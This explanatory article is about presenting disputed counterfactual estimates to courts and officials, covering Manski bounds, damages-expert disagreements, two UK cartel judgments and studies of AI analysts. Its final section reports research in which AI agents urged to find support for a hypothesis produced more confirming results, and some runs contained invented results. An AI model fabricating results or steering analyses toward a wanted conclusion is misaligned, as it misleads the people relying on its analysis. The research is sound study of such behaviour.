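# How AI advisors should present disputed counterfactual estimates to decision makers

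## What a counterfactual number is and why it can be disputed

A counterfactual number is an estimate of what would have happened if some event had gone differently, or of the difference the event made. Courts need such numbers to compensate an injured worker for lost pay or a cartel's customers for inflated prices. Governments need them to judge whether a training programme was worth its budget. People can observe only what did happen, so the estimate rests partly on data and partly on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Competent people often disagree about those assumptions.

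Judges, boards and officials now ask AI systems questions of this kind. An AI advisor is a language model, or a system built on one, that someone consults before making a decision. It has to choose how to present its answer as well as what to answer.

### One question in three formats

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI advisor what an injured worker would have earned without the injury. The worker is 40, earned $50,000 a year in a warehouse before the accident, and can no longer work. For simplicity, all amounts are in today's money, before tax, and not discounted for early payment.

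The advisor could reply with a point estimate, a single figure given as the best guess, such as "about $1.35 million". A single figure is easy to use in a judgment or a settlement offer. It can also act as an anchor, a number that people see before making a judgment and that shifts their judgment towards it.

The AI advisor could reply with a range, such as "between $1.1 million and $1.6 million, with 80% probability". A range gives a lower and an upper figure, ideally with the probability that the true value lies between them.

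Or the advisor could offer an assumption menu, a short table of the disputed assumptions with the figure that follows from each choice:

| | Stops work at 62 | Stops work at 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the same job at $50,000 | $1.10 million | $1.35 million |
| Promoted at 45 to a job at $60,000 | $1.27 million | $1.57 million |

The four figures come from two forks, the retirement age and the promotion. A fork is a step in an analysis where two or more defensible choices lead to different figures. The shorter answers can be traced to the same table. The point estimate is the top right cell without its labels. The range runs roughly from the smallest cell to the largest, and its "80%" adds the advisor's judgment of how likely each combination is, which is not in the table. An insurer's lawyer who believes that warehouse workers rarely work until 67 can dispute the right-hand column, but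 if given only the $1.35 million, would have nothing specific to dispute until somebody asked how the advisor got there.

### The outcome that nobody observes

Statisticians write the effect of an event as the difference between two potential outcomes. If Y(1) is a worker's earnings with an injury and Y(0) is the same worker's earnings without it, the effect of the injury is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both values for the same unit, whether a person, a firm or a plot of land. Holland (1986) called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

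Courts do the same subtraction in the opposite order. *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* (Allen, Brain and Lacerda, 2025), a chapter of a manual on scientific evidence for American judges, defines damages as the plaintiff's economic position in the but-for world, an imagined world in which the wrongful act did not occur, minus the plaintiff's actual position. The warehouse worker now earns nothing, so Y(1) is zero and the loss equals Y(0), the figure the lawyer asked for.

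For the years after a trial, Y(1) is a forecast too, but in 2040 somebody can look up what the worker earned. Nobody will ever be able to look up Y(0). The usual test of a forecaster who gives ranges is coverage, the share of those ranges that contain the true value. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so a calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges have coverage of 80%. Because coverage can't be measured for estimates of Y(0), evidence about the advisor's calibration has to come from questions with known answers, and applying it to the case at hand requires a further assumption.

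Holland described two ways around the problem. The scientific solution assumes that things stay the same, for example that the worker, who earned $50,000 last year, would have gone on earning it. Holland's example was a light switch. People believe they know what would have happened had they left the switch alone because they assume the room behaves the same from one minute to the next. They would be less sure if the light had been flickering all evening. The statistical solution estimates an average over a population, such as the mean earnings of uninjured warehouse workers of the same age, instead of an outcome for a single unit. Holland stressed that both solutions depend on assumptions nobody can test.

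Taking an average also changes the estimand, the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. The average earnings of workers like this one are a different estimand from what this worker would have earned, and very good data on the average may leave the individual figure highly uncertain. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) contains a theorem that makes this gap precise. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in two possible worlds. In one, a treatment changes nobody's outcome. In the other, it reverses the order, so that someone who would score 0.9 without it scores 0.1 with it. The treated group has the same even spread in both worlds, as does the untreated group, so a randomised trial yields identical data in both, even with infinitely many participants. If a person scored 0.9 without treatment, their score with treatment would have been either 0.9 or 0.1. The guess with the smallest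 worst-case error is 0.5, which is off by 0.4 in either world. Few real treatments reverse a population's order like this, but an analyst who rules out the possibility must rely on something other than the trial data.

Tribunals have to name a sum even when the counterfactual is disputed. In August 2026 the Personal Injury Commission of New South Wales assessed damages of A$950,000 for Andrew Duong, a 34-year-old injured in a car crash on the way to work, according to Information Age's *AI jobs 'uncertainty' sees worker's injury payout rise* (2026). The total included a "buffer" of A$400,000 for future loss of earning capacity, which the two sides had disputed at the hearing. Commission member Philip Carr justified the buffer by citing Duong's injuries, his remaining working life of more than three decades, and the uncertainty that AI brings to any occupation. Carr didn't put a separate amount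 on AI, so a reader who expects AI to disturb the job market less than he did cannot work out how much to subtract.

### Uncertainty that more data would shrink

The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes two sources of doubt that reports often confuse. Statistical imprecision arises because an analyst sees only a sample, and it vanishes as the sample grows. An identification problem remains however large the sample is, and only better data or further assumptions help.

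In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, half took a job-training course. Of those who took it, 60% found work, compared with 40% of the others. The gap is 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 26. With 100,000 people, the interval would narrow to about 19.4 to 20.6, but it still wouldn't show that the course raised employment by about 20 points. An ordinary confidence interval measures only statistical imprecision, which is how much the gap would vary from one sample to another. It doesn't address the identification problem, which is how to tell how much of the gap the course caused. If the people who signed up were already keener to work, the gap overstates the course's effect, and a larger survey measures the same misleading gap more precisely.

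AI systems add some variation of their own, which is easy to notice and can distract from the larger issue. ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output* describes a 2024 trust dispute in which a judge named Schopf asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, on three computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have grown to by January 2021. The answers were $949,070, $948,209 and $951,000. A spreadsheet would remove this difference of about 0.3%, but it would not settle the underlying dispute, in which a beneficiary argued that the trustee should have sold a rental property in the Bahamas in 2004. Schopf's question already assumed the fund and the dates, which were the counterfactual part.

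### Manski's bounds, worked through

Manski's method starts by assuming only that the missing outcomes fall within their logical limits, which for an employment rate are 0% and 100%. For the training course, the calculation fills in the missing half of each scenario with these two limits.

- If everybody took the course, the half who did take it would have a rate of 60%. The rate for the other half is unknown. Overall employment would be at least 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30%, and at most 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 100 = 80%.
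- If nobody took it, the half who in fact stayed away would have a rate of 40%, and the rate for the takers is unknown. Overall employment would be at least 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 20%, and at most 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 70%.

Each of these ranges is 50 points wide because the width equals the share of people whose outcome in that scenario is counterfactual. The average effect of the course is the difference between the scenarios, so it could be anywhere from −40 points (30 − 70) to +60 points (80 − 20).

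That range is 100 points wide, half the width of the range without any data, which runs from −100 to +100. But it still includes zero, so the data don't show whether the course helps or hurts. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) notes that worst-case bounds on an effect always include zero.

Now suppose that the course never lowers anyone's chance of finding work. The lower limit rises to 0. The upper limit stays at +60, because the course harms nobody in the most favourable case, where no taker would have found work without it and every non-taker would have found work with it.

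If we assume instead that takers and non-takers are otherwise alike, the non-takers would have reached 60% with the course and the takers 40% without it. The effect is then a single figure, 60 − 40 = +20 percentage points. Random assignment would make this assumption credible, but Manski regards such assumptions as rarely credible when people choose for themselves.

Intermediate assumptions are also possible. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes one that suits courses that attract motivated people. It assumes that if both groups took the course, or neither did, those who sign up would on average do at least as well as those who don't. In the example, non-takers would then have reached at most 60% with the course, and takers at least 40% without it, so the effect cannot exceed +20 percentage points.

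| Assumption added to the same data | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −40 to +60 |
| The course harms nobody | 0 to +60 |
| Takers would do at least as well as non-takers under equal conditions | −40 to +20 |
| The course harms nobody, and takers would do at least as well | 0 to +20 |
| Takers and non-takers are otherwise alike | +20 |

For anyone who thinks the course attracted the more employable half of the population, +20 is the upper bound, though it looked like a sensible central estimate.

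Assumptions can also narrow a range by linking several sets of data. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records, taken separately, put their patients' chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If an analyst assumes that the three groups of patients have the same chance, only the values common to all three ranges remain, which are 50% to 60%. The narrowest original range, 40% to 70%, does not affect the result. If the ranges had not overlapped, the data would have refuted the assumption, but many assumptions are never tested this way.

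### Incredible certitude

Manski calls it "incredible certitude" when analysts report exact predictions or estimates that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. In one form, "dueling certitudes", analysts start from different assumptions and reach contradictory predictions, each stated as settled. In another, analysts choose assumptions to reach a conclusion fixed beforehand. Litigation encourages both, and AI makes the second easy. Koebler (2026) reported in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* that an expert witness in a $61 million lawsuit over a fatal explosion had used ChatGPT to write a report defending 3M. The title quotes the request.

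In Manski's account, researchers drift towards "assumptions far stronger than they can persuasively defend" because scientific communities reward strong and novel findings and the public rewards simple answers. Dishonesty is not the usual cause. Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility is that a conclusion becomes less believable as the assumptions behind it get stronger. The table for the training course illustrates this, since the range shrinks from 100 points in the first row to zero in the last while the data stay the same. The whole gain in precision comes from assumptions about people that a reasonable critic could reject.

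Many researchers find the wide ranges useless. The statistician William Cochran helped develop worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers in the 1950s but later played them down because the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) acknowledges that such bounds are often uninteresting in practice. Another defence of the single figure comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that scientists must choose among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well and may favour the simpler ones. Manski answers that nobody has shown that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and that Friedman did not consider reporting what each plausible hypothesis predicts. In an earlier paper, *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), Manski conceded that giving a single figure may have some appeal in limited contexts but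 rejected it as a general habit.

The criticism applies most strongly to assumptions that the analyst leaves unstated. It is less useful for deciding how far down the table to go. Neither "the course harms nobody" nor "takers would do at least as well" implies the other, and Manski says that the Law does not provide a way to assess credibility. An employment officer who has seen people lose months of job search to a bad course may reject the claim that an economist finds obvious.

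The need to make one decision also doesn't settle which figure to report. Manski recommends decision rules that use a range directly, such as minimax regret, which selects the action whose worst shortfall from the best available action is smallest. Suppose the training course costs as much as a 15-point gain in employment is worth, and an official must offer it to everybody or to nobody. With no assumptions, the worst shortfall is 55 points from offering the course (if the effect is −40) and 45 from refusing it (if the effect is +60), so the rule selects refusal. If we assume the course harms nobody, the worst shortfalls are 15 and 45, and the rule selects the course. If we also assume that takers would do at least as well as non-takers, they are 15 and 5, and the rule selects refusal again. If the effect is exactly +20, the course is worth its cost.

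## How damages experts arrive at different figures

In most lawsuits over money, each side hires a damages expert, usually an economist or an accountant, to estimate what the claimant lost. The two experts can apply the same method to the same records and still reach figures that are millions apart. The method requires many choices, and disagreeing on two or three of them is enough to produce a gap that large.

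### From a wrongful act to a sum of money

Allen and colleagues describe the standard calculation, which has four main steps.

1. The expert turns the legal claim into an economic one. The estimate has to cover the harm from the unlawful act and nothing else. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected a damages model that mixed the effects of several alleged wrongs when only one was still at issue.
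2. The expert describes the but-for world. The defendant behaves lawfully in it, and the foreseeable economic consequences follow. Everything else stays as it was.
3. For each year, the expert estimates the claimant's income in both worlds and subtracts the actual figure from the but-for figure.
4. The expert converts the yearly differences into one sum on a single valuation date. Future losses shrink, because money paid today can earn interest, and past losses grow for the same reason.

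Disputes can arise at every step. The guide illustrates them with invented cases, including these:

| Point in dispute | Case | Claimant's position | Defendant's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which loss the law compensates | A farm owner withdraws from a sale after the agent finds a buyer | $60,000, the agent's lost fee | $1,000, the agent's costs |
| What caused the loss | A smoker who worked with a hazardous chemical falls ill | All lost wages | A fraction, because smoking did most of the harm |
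| What the defendant would lawfully have done | A copier firm's long contracts unlawfully shut out a rival | Had no contracts with customers | Signed medium-term contracts |
| What the claimant would have done | A county takes empty land for a transit line | $18 million, as a site for condominiums | $2 million, as empty land |
| How the market would have reacted | A printer maker unlawfully excludes a rival ink seller | The rival would have charged the printer maker's price | Other sellers would have entered and cut the price |
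| What the future would have held | An investor breaks a promise to fund a startup | Profits in the business plan | The value implied by recent share sales |
| What a market price reveals | A tyre maker's negligence destroys an airliner | $42 million, since airlines sell only their worse aircraft | $23 million, the going price for used ones |

Experts also disagree about tax, the valuation date and the interest rate. Whether interest is simple or compound also changes the figure. At 7%, a loss of $100 ten years before trial becomes $170 with simple interest and $197 with compound interest.

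Lawyers make some of these choices. Each side's lawyers may tell their expert which lawful conduct to assume, and they can pick it with hindsight. In the guide's example, a chief executive wasted company money on acquisitions. The shareholders' expert assumes that the company would otherwise have paid the money out as dividends. The executive's expert assumes that the company would have spent it on internal projects just as unprofitable as the acquisitions, which makes the damages far smaller.

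### One worker, six figures

In this example, a 42-year-old worker who earned $60,000 a year can no longer work. The guide's standard method for lost earnings multiplies each future year's expected income by the probability that the person would have been alive, in the labour force and employed. The figures below use a simpler version, which assumes steady work until a fixed retirement age.

The court awards the whole loss at once, and the worker can invest the money, so the expert discounts future years. But the worker's wages would also have grown. The net discount rate, r, combines the two effects and is roughly the interest rate minus wage growth. With interest at 4% and wages growing at 3%, r is about 1%. The loss t years from now is then worth 60,000/(1 + r)^t today, and adding up n years gives:

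present value = annual loss × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

At r = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but the loss is simply n × $60,000.

| Net discount rate | 25 more years of work, to age 67 | 20 more years of work, to age 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.50 million | $1.20 million |
| 1% | $1.32 million | $1.08 million |
| 3% | $1.04 million | $0.89 million |

A claimant's expert who chooses a 0% discount rate and retirement at 67 reports a loss of $1.50 million. A defendant's expert can agree about the salary, the injury and the arithmetic but report $0.89 million by choosing a 3% rate and retirement at 62.

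How much the assumed retirement age changes the damages estimate depends on the discount rate. The last five years of work are worth $300,000 at a 0% rate but only about $150,000 at 3%, because discounting reduces the value of the most distant years the most.

### How far forensic economists differ

Forensic economists are economists who give expert evidence in legal disputes. Their professional body, the National Association of Forensic Economics (NAFE), has members whom researchers have surveyed repeatedly about the inputs they use. Rosenbaum, Schap and Luthy (2018), in *2017 Survey of NAFE Members*, invited 565 members to take part, and 33.1% replied, or about 187 people. Schap (2018), in *Reflections on the 2017 NAFE Member Survey Results*, gave their answers for a loss lasting 30 years:

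| Annual rate over 30 years | Median | Middle half of answers | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in pay and benefits | 2.91% | 2.33% to 3.20% | 0% to 5.00% |
| Interest rate | 3.25% | 3.00% to 4.15% | 0.75% to 8.60% |
| Net discount rate | 1.00% | 0.32% to 1.55% | −3.60% to 4.00% |

For the 42-year-old who would have worked to 67, the middle half of the net discount rates gives a loss between $1.24 million and $1.44 million. The most extreme rates give $0.94 million and $2.50 million. The worked example's rates of 0% and 3% both fall outside the middle half, so an expert who used either would be in a minority, though not alone.

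The members also took their rates from different sources. About half (50.8%) based wage growth on a historical average, and 20.0% used public forecasts. For interest rates, 28.0% used a historical average, 23.6% used current yields on bonds of several maturities, and 16.5% used the current rate on one type of investment. Those who averaged past interest rates used periods of 5 to 90 years, with a median of 20. The choice of period alone can change an award substantially, because including the very high interest rates of the early 1980s raises the average and lowers the damages.

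The mean net discount rate that experts chose also fell over time, from 2.13% in 1999 to 0.98% in 2017. That change would raise the 42-year-old's loss from $1.15 million to $1.32 million. NAFE's *Evaluating Business Losses in a Forensic Setting & Forensic Expert Survey Results* (2022) lists a later survey, which invited members of three expert bodies in early 2021. The 2017 and 2021 surveys both came before the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, so neither reliably shows what experts would choose now.

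The wording of the questions may have led some members to give rates that differ from the ones they use in real cases. *Excerpts from "2017 Survey of NAFE Members"*, by Rosenbaum, Schap and Luthy, reports that these members called the wording "forced" because it asked them to imagine a judge who dictated part of the method. They said they had never met such a judge.

We can't tell from these figures whether experts adjust their rates to suit whoever hires them. On average, members got 59.4% of their new cases from plaintiffs' lawyers and 39.2% from defendants' lawyers. An expert who works for both sides has a reason to be consistent, since an opposing lawyer can quote an earlier report. But the averages could be the same if each member worked for only one side. Members also earned an average of 73.6% of their taxable labour income from forensic consulting, so most of them depended on being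 hired again.

### Royal Mail and BT v DAF

A British cartel case shows in detail how two experts can reach different figures. In 2016 the European Commission found that DAF and four other truck makers had colluded on prices from 1997 to 2011. The postal company Royal Mail and the telecoms company BT had spent about £306 million on DAF's trucks in that period. They sued for the overcharge, the amount by which the actual price exceeded the price in the but-for world. The Commission hadn't decided whether the collusion raised prices, so the claimants had to prove that it did.

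The Competition Appeal Tribunal's 2023 judgment in *Royal Mail Group Limited v DAF Trucks Limited* followed a 25-day trial with 48 expert reports. The claimants' economist, James Harvey, estimated an average overcharge of 9.95% for Royal Mail and 11.1% for BT. DAF's economist, Damien Neven, estimated it at between −0.7% and +0.4%, results that were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Both experts used regression, which fits an equation relating truck prices to costs, demand and other factors. One term in the equation applies only during the cartel years, and its size is the estimated overcharge. Each expert's models explained around 95% of the variation in prices, so comparing goodness of fit could not show whose estimate was right. The estimates differed because of four modelling decisions.

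The experts chose different years to compare. Harvey compared the years before the cartel with the cartel's early years, which gave an overcharge of 11.6%, and separately compared the cartel's later years with the years after it ended. Neven pooled all the years from 1995 to 2017 and found a slightly negative overcharge. Harvey's approach allows the cartel's effect to change over time and keeps the 2008 financial crisis out of the early comparison. DAF's records before 2004 didn't give the cost of each truck, and Neven's approach uses many more sales with good cost data. The tribunal saw advantages in both approaches and did not choose between them.

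Currency mattered more, because DAF sold trucks in Britain for pounds but paid most of its costs in euros, and the pound rose sharply just as the cartel began. Suppose a product sells for £100 and costs €80 to make. When a pound is worth €1, the profit is €20. If the pound rises to €1.10 and the price stays at £100, the profit becomes €30. Harvey worked in euros at current exchange rates, so the extra €10 would count as an effect of the cartel in his model. That is right only if competition would otherwise have removed the extra profit almost immediately. Neven worked in pounds, using an exchange rate that DAF set once a year for its budget. His model would show no cartel effect when the price stayed at £100, even if the cartel was the reason it hadn't fallen. The tribunal thought the truth lay between the two, with Neven's method somewhat better. It doubted that any regression could separate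 the effect of the cartel from that of the stronger pound, since both changes happened at the same time.

The third decision concerned the financial crisis, when demand for trucks collapsed. Neven relied on the ordinary demand terms in his equation. Harvey did the same at first and found an overcharge of only 1% to 2%. He then added separate terms for 2008, 2009 and 2010, which in effect removed those years from the measurement, and his estimate rose to between 6% and 14%. His reports left out the earlier result, which emerged only when he gave evidence at the trial. The tribunal was unhappy about the omission but didn't reject his reasoning. DAF's witnesses had described customers cancelling orders for trucks that the factory had already built, and the tribunal accepted that such a shock might have changed how DAF set prices. It found the arguments on this issue evenly balanced.

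Finally, DAF charged extra for trucks that met new European emissions standards, beyond the added cost of making them. The experts broadly agreed on the size of this premium. Neven thought buyers were paying for improvements to the trucks, while Harvey blamed the cartel. Records of the truck makers' meetings showed them discussing what to charge for the new technology, and the tribunal sided with Harvey on this issue, where less than £2 million was at stake.

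The tribunal set the overcharge at 5% for both claimants, about half of what they had asked for. That comes to roughly £13 million for Royal Mail and £2.2 million for BT, before interest and tax. The tribunal declined to build up the figure issue by issue, saying that would be "an exercise in spurious accuracy".

The Competition Appeal Tribunal also criticised both economists. It found that reasonable experts could disagree about currency, the crisis and emissions, yet each man had firmly taken the side that helped his client. This can happen in two ways. An expert can revise a model after seeing an unwelcome result, as Harvey did. A party can also choose an expert whose sincere views already suit it. DAF had first engaged Neven in 2013, three years before the Commission's decision, though his early witness statements did not mention this engagement. He believed it was implausible that the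 cartel had raised prices, and the Tribunal thought this had probably influenced DAF's choice. Even if every expert is honest, a court that hears only experts picked this way gets a skewed sample of professional opinion.

DAF also argued that Royal Mail and BT had recovered the overcharge from their own customers through higher prices for stamps and phone lines. DAF's expert on the issue, Mark Bezant, estimated that Royal Mail had passed on between 75% and 139% of the overcharge and BT 100%. Harvey thought it highly unlikely that they had passed on any. A majority of the tribunal found the link between truck costs and stamp prices too remote. DAF appealed, and in 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld the majority's approach. *Granville Technology Group Limited (in Liquidation) & Ors v LG Display Co* (2026), a later Court of Appeal judgment in a cartel case, summarises that ruling.

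### The broad axe

English judges use what they call a "broad axe" to set damages that the evidence cannot fix precisely. *Granville* shows how widely the estimates put to a judge can differ. Computer sellers that had gone out of business claimed damages over a cartel of flat-screen makers, including LG, that ran between 2001 and 2006. LG's economist, David Parker, used a regression with semiconductor sales as the measure of demand, and estimated an overcharge of 5.7% on monitors and 2.4% on notebooks. The claimants' economist, Rob Van der Laan, preferred a different kind of model, but he also showed that Parker's estimates rose to 30.1% and 21.7% if the equation took account of prices two to three months earlier.

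The trial judge preferred Parker's model, but adjusted its results upwards for two weaknesses he considered modest. He settled on overcharges of 8% for monitors, 4% for notebooks and 14% for televisions. The claimants said they had passed none of the overcharge on to their customers, while LG said they had passed on all of it. The judge concluded that the answer lay between 50% and 100%, and chose 65%.

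On 1 April 2026 the Court of Appeal changed all of these figures. The judge had written that he was erring on the side of under-compensation, but an earlier ruling had established that courts should not lean in either direction. The appeal judges had no evidence of how far this had affected his figures, and a new trial would have been disproportionate, so they substituted their own percentages "in a more or less arbitrary way". They set the overcharge at 10% for monitors, 6% for notebooks and 16% for televisions, and the amount passed on at 60%. Each overcharge rose by two percentage points, which was an increase of half for notebooks but only a seventh for televisions. For every £1,000 the claimants spent on monitors, the damages they could recover for overcharge they had not passed on rose from £28 to £40.

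The case for the broad axe is that the alternatives are worse. Claimants can't prove exactly what prices would have been without the cartel, so if courts insisted on exact proof, cartel members would often pay nothing despite having broken the law. Precision also costs money, as the 48 reports in the truck case show. The Court of Appeal also argued for an award near the middle of the range when the evidence makes no figure within it more probable than another, because this minimizes the largest possible error and shares the risk about equally between the parties.

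One objection to midpoints is that they reward extreme claims. If a court split the difference between overcharge estimates of 0% and 10%, it would award 5%, but a claimant who had asked for 20% would have received 10%. Each extra point claimed would add half a point to the award. The incentive is also lopsided, because claimants have no upper limit, while defendants can't easily argue for an overcharge below zero. A high claim may also anchor the judge's estimate.

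This objection is strong against courts that split the difference between the parties, but weaker against the Court of Appeal's approach, which uses the range that remains after the judge has weighed the evidence. In *Granville*, the midpoint between 5.7% and 30.1% was about 18%, but the claimants got 10% on monitors because the trial judge had rejected the model behind the higher figure. The truck case is harder to defend on this ground because the tribunal's 5% is almost exactly halfway between the two experts' results, even though it gave reasons for rejecting both.

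The midpoint also leaves out information if the court thinks one end of the range is more likely than the other. For uncertain future income, Allen and colleagues recommend the expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. A firm with a 40% chance of earning $1 million and a 60% chance of earning $16 million has an expected profit of $10 million, while the midpoint is $8.5 million. The Court of Appeal allows for this, since it expects a midpoint only where there is no particular reason to choose another figure.

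A more serious problem is that when a court picks a broad-axe figure, it leaves the disputed assumptions undecided. The truck case was the first of many such claims to reach trial in the UK, and DAF alone faced about 1,700 claims across 19 jurisdictions. Experts in later cases can't learn from the 5% whether to work in pounds or euros, or how to treat 2009. The figure is also harder to challenge than a finding about exchange rates, because a losing party has little to say against a round number in the middle of a range.

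### What an advisor with no client could do

An AI advisor to the court would have no client to please and no future work to win. That removes one source of bias, although AI analysts with the same data also reach different answers. The advisor's more practical advantage is that it could run both experts' models. The tribunal in the truck case noted that it could not directly see the full details of the experts' equations. An advisor with the data could change each disputed choice in turn and report every result, including any that either side would rather leave out. The tribunal would then have seen Harvey's 1% to 2% from the start.

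The judgment gives enough information to do this roughly for Royal Mail. The emissions premium accounted for about half a percentage point of Harvey's 9.95%. In a chart he produced, the currency issue was worth just under twice as much as the financial crisis. If these three issues explain the whole gap between the experts, their approximate sizes are as follows.

| Issue | Share of the gap, in percentage points | The tribunal's view |
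|---|---|---|
| Currency | 6 | Neven's approach had more merit |
| Financial crisis | 3 | Evenly balanced |
| Emissions premium | 0.5 | Mostly agreed with Harvey |

Suppose the claimants get half of the crisis effect and all of the emissions premium, together about 2 points. To reach 5%, they also need about 3 points from currency, or nearly half of that effect. But the tribunal thought DAF's economist had the stronger argument on currency. A judge who gave the claimants only a third of the currency effect would arrive at about 4%. That one-point difference is worth more than £2 million to Royal Mail, and it depends on how much of the currency effect the claimants should get, which the parties could have argued about directly.

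The Competition Appeal Tribunal's concern about spurious accuracy was reasonable, because the three effects overlap. Harvey's extra terms for 2008 to 2010 also absorbed the effect of the pound's steep fall in 2008, so an advisor cannot simply add the rows together and would have to rerun the models for each combination of choices. It could also identify which facts would narrow the range. On currency, the missing fact was how quickly truck makers adjust their British prices when the pound moves, and the tribunal had no evidence of how DAF had done so.

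Some courts have found a single damages total unworkable. In a 1996 case between Litton and Honeywell, cited by Allen and colleagues, Litton's expert gave the jury one lump sum for several acts. Some of those acts later dropped out of the case, and the judge ordered a new trial on damages because the jury had no rational basis for reducing the sum. According to the guide, an expert would ideally let the court work out the damages for any combination of acts, but ten acts would require more than 1,000 separate studies.

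Software can easily do that many calculations, but no judge will read 1,000 results, so the advisor has to choose the assumptions that matter most. In the truck case, currency and the financial crisis clearly belong in an assumption menu, while the emissions premium could go in a note beneath it. For the injured 42-year-old, the menu could be the table of six figures. A judge who finds that the worker would have retired at 62 and that 1% is the right rate can award $1.08 million and give a reason for each choice.

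## How AI analysts get different answers from the same data

An AI advisor has to choose a method even when it has no client. Suppose an official gives an AI agent (a language model that can write and run code) the records of a job-training programme and asks how much the programme raised earnings. The agent must decide whether to use annual or hourly pay, what to do about people with missing records, which differences between participants and non-participants to adjust for, and what kind of equation to fit. Its report rarely covers all these decisions. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) compared the code and reports from 204 AI analyses of one dataset. The reports alone revealed about 64% of the decisions in the code.

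Human analysts also reach different answers, and their reports revealed even less, about 53%. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) had at least five researchers reanalyse the data behind one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance. With AI agents, researchers can repeat such comparisons thousands of times and change one instruction while holding everything else fixed.

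### Nearly 5,000 analyses of three questions

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave agents three datasets, each with a hypothesis to test:

- Football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin.
- AI assistance makes programmers take longer over their tasks. The data came from a randomised trial.
- Americans who watch more television news have policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely.

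The researchers fixed the estimand for each question so that agents would not disagree just because they measured different things. For the question about referees, the estimand was the difference in the probability of a red card after adjustment for other factors. The agents chose everything else. They used four models from 2025, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and completed 4,946 runs.

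Estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive, even among analyses that passed a later quality check. The agents differed in how many control variables they included, which regression method they used, how they calculated standard errors and whether they pooled several years of surveys.

Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents five personas, which are instructions that set an analyst's attitude. One was neutral, a sceptical one told the agent to expect the hypothesis to be false, and one told it to expect the hypothesis to be true. The other two told the agent to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the more insistent of these two than under the sceptical persona, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. Telling the agent to expect the hypothesis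 to be true, without telling it to search, made only a modest difference. The choice of model also affected the results, mostly on the programming and referee questions.

An AI auditor then read the full record of every run and rejected 34% of them for faults such as invented results or the wrong estimand. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three personas that did not ask for a search, and 53% and 57% under the two that did. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analyst models and had the lowest rejection rate, 18%. Its analyses may have been better, or the auditor may have been more lenient because it shares the analyst's habits.

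Much of the spread in estimates comes from choices the request doesn't specify. When the researchers gave agents the written method of one human team that had studied the referees, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's figure. But the agreement doesn't show that the team's method was right.

### When one fork explains most of the spread

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) let the agents choose the measure as well. They gave 150 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the American stock market. Each agent estimated the average yearly change in each of six features of the market. For each feature, the researchers looked for the one analytical choice that best predicted an agent's estimate.

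| Feature of the market | Most influential fork | Variance explained | Width of the middle half of estimates, in points a year | Width among agents that made the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Dollars or shares | 95% | 10.69 | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Quoted spread | Logarithms or plain values | 88% | 0.43 | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| Price impact | Type of measure | 62% | 10.34 | 1.35 to 2.59, leaving out one group of six agents |
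| Volatility | Logarithms or plain values | 21% | 0.54 | 0.005 to 0.12 |
| Market efficiency | Absolute or signed values | 17% | 2.43 | 1.45 to 2.73 |
| Realised spread | How to weight trades | 14% | 5.28 | 1.26 to 3.26 |

Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew about 6.1% a year, while agents that measured it in shares found that it fell about 4.6% a year. Both can be right, because the price of a share rose over the decade. The median of all 150 estimates was +5.84%, mainly because most agents counted dollars. An assumption menu with one row for dollars and one for shares would convey almost everything the 150 runs showed. The user may also know which measure the question was about, while the agent had to guess.

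This is the best case for a short menu, and it covers only about half of the questions. If one fork explains a share R² of the variance, the standard deviation that remains within each option is on average √(1 − R²) of the original. For trading volume that is 22%, so a two-row menu removes most of the variation. For price impact it is 62%, and for the realised spread 93%. A user who received a two-row menu for the realised spread would wrongly conclude that the choice of how to weight trades explained most of the disagreement. The advisor would need more rows, or a range within each row. For volatility, the fork explains only 21% of the variance but sharply narrows the middle half of the estimates, probably because a few extreme estimates account for most of the variance.

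Running the same model many times doesn't reliably reveal an important analytical choice. Gao and Xiao repeated the exercise with 35 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 34 measured volume by counting shares. The middle half of the Codex volume estimates spanned only 1.7 points, against 10.69 for Claude Code. Someone who saw only the Codex results would think the answer was fairly secure, although the agents had merely made the same default choice. Among the Claude models, 87% of Sonnet agents used one type of measure for market efficiency, while every Opus agent used another. None of the 150 agents tried a method that 58% of human teams had used in an earlier study of similar questions, though the wording of the instructions may have discouraged it.

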